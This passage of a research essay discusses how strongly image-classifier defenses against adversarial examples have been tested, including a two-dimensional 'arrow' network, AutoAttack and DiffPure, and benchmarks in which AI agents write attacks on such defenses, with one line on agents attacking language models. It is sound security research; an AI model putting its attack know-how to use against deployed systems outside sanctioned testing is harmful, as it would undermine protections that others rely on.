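The arrows in the main network rotate in two dimensions. With four dimensions, clean accuracy rose from 86.81% to 92.06%, but robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. This could mean either that the two-dimensional network's robustness is real but delicate or that its design hides errors. Habibi and colleagues suggest that two-dimensional arrows are too tightly linked for an attacker to move them separately. The two-dimensional network may instead have gradients that are less useful to an attacker. Attackers could test this by computing adversarial examples on the four-dimensional network and trying them on the two-dimensional one, much as Zhang and colleagues did with CrossMax.

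A stricter test would be easy to run on a version of the defense without randomness. In one of Habibi and colleagues' experiments, that version scored 76.81%, about the same as the random version. This counts in the defense's favor, because the score doesn't depend on randomness confusing the attack. Habibi and colleagues used a version of AutoAttack for random defenses, which leaves out FAB and Square Attack. Anyone could run all four components of standard AutoAttack on the fixed version, which seems to meet RobustBench's rules.

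The paper's comparison with purification is out of date. It describes DiffPure's 71.29% as the best earlier result for a randomized defense, although attacks using exact gradients had already lowered that figure to 39.45% with a majority vote.

### Can AI agents run the attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each defense needs its own attack. That still applies to fixed programs such as AutoAttack, but an AI agent can read a defense's paper and code, then write an attack for it.

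*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how well agents attack defenses. Each agent receives a description of a defense and its working code, and has to produce adversarial images that fool it. Scoring is easy because a program can check whether they do. The benchmark contains 24 defenses rewritten as clean exercises for a self-study course and 51 real implementations from published research.

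In July 2025, the best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defenses. Claude Opus 4, the strongest single model on the real defenses, broke 30% of them. In an earlier version from March 2025, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), the best single agent had broken 21%. The gap between exercises and real code suggests that untidy research software was a large part of the difficulty. Carlini and colleagues struggled with this software too, and could get the defenses to run from only 46 of the 211 suitable papers with public code.

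Agents can probably do more now than these scores show, because models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. In *Claudini* (2026), agents that wrote attacks on language models did much worse without access to earlier methods, so they were mainly building on known techniques. Known techniques may be enough to break many image defenses. Zhang and colleagues needed no new ones against "Ensemble everything everywhere", and they write that breaking a defense today is mostly a matter of applying existing techniques carefully.

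Designers could run such agents before publishing, as they already run AutoAttack. They could easily confirm a successful attack by separately checking that the changes stay within the budget, but they would learn less from a failed one. Suppose 95 of every 100 new defenses are breakable and an agent breaks 37% of those. About 60 breakable defenses would survive along with the 5 sound ones, so a surviving defense would still have a 92% chance of being breakable.

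### Does this shut out new ideas?

Researchers who expect every defense except adversarial training and certified defenses to fail could dismiss a good idea. RobustBench's rules could make this worse by keeping unusual designs off a leaderboard that people consult. Designers also have a reason to work on whatever the leaderboard accepts.

But a low starting expectation only raises the amount of evidence that a new defense needs. In the example above, suppose a better team of attackers could break 95% of the breakable defenses. It would miss only about 5, and the 5 sound ones would survive too. With the same starting assumption, the stronger test would raise a surviving defense's chance of being sound from 8% to about 50%.

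New approaches, such as Qin and colleagues' smoothness training, have passed strong tests. RobustBench's rules exclude randomized smoothing, but researchers also accept its results because a proof supports them.

Similarly, Zhang and colleagues don't object to designers returning to approaches that failed before, because both adversarial training and the fast version by Wong and colleagues began that way. The fast version revived one-step training after others had wrongly dismissed it.
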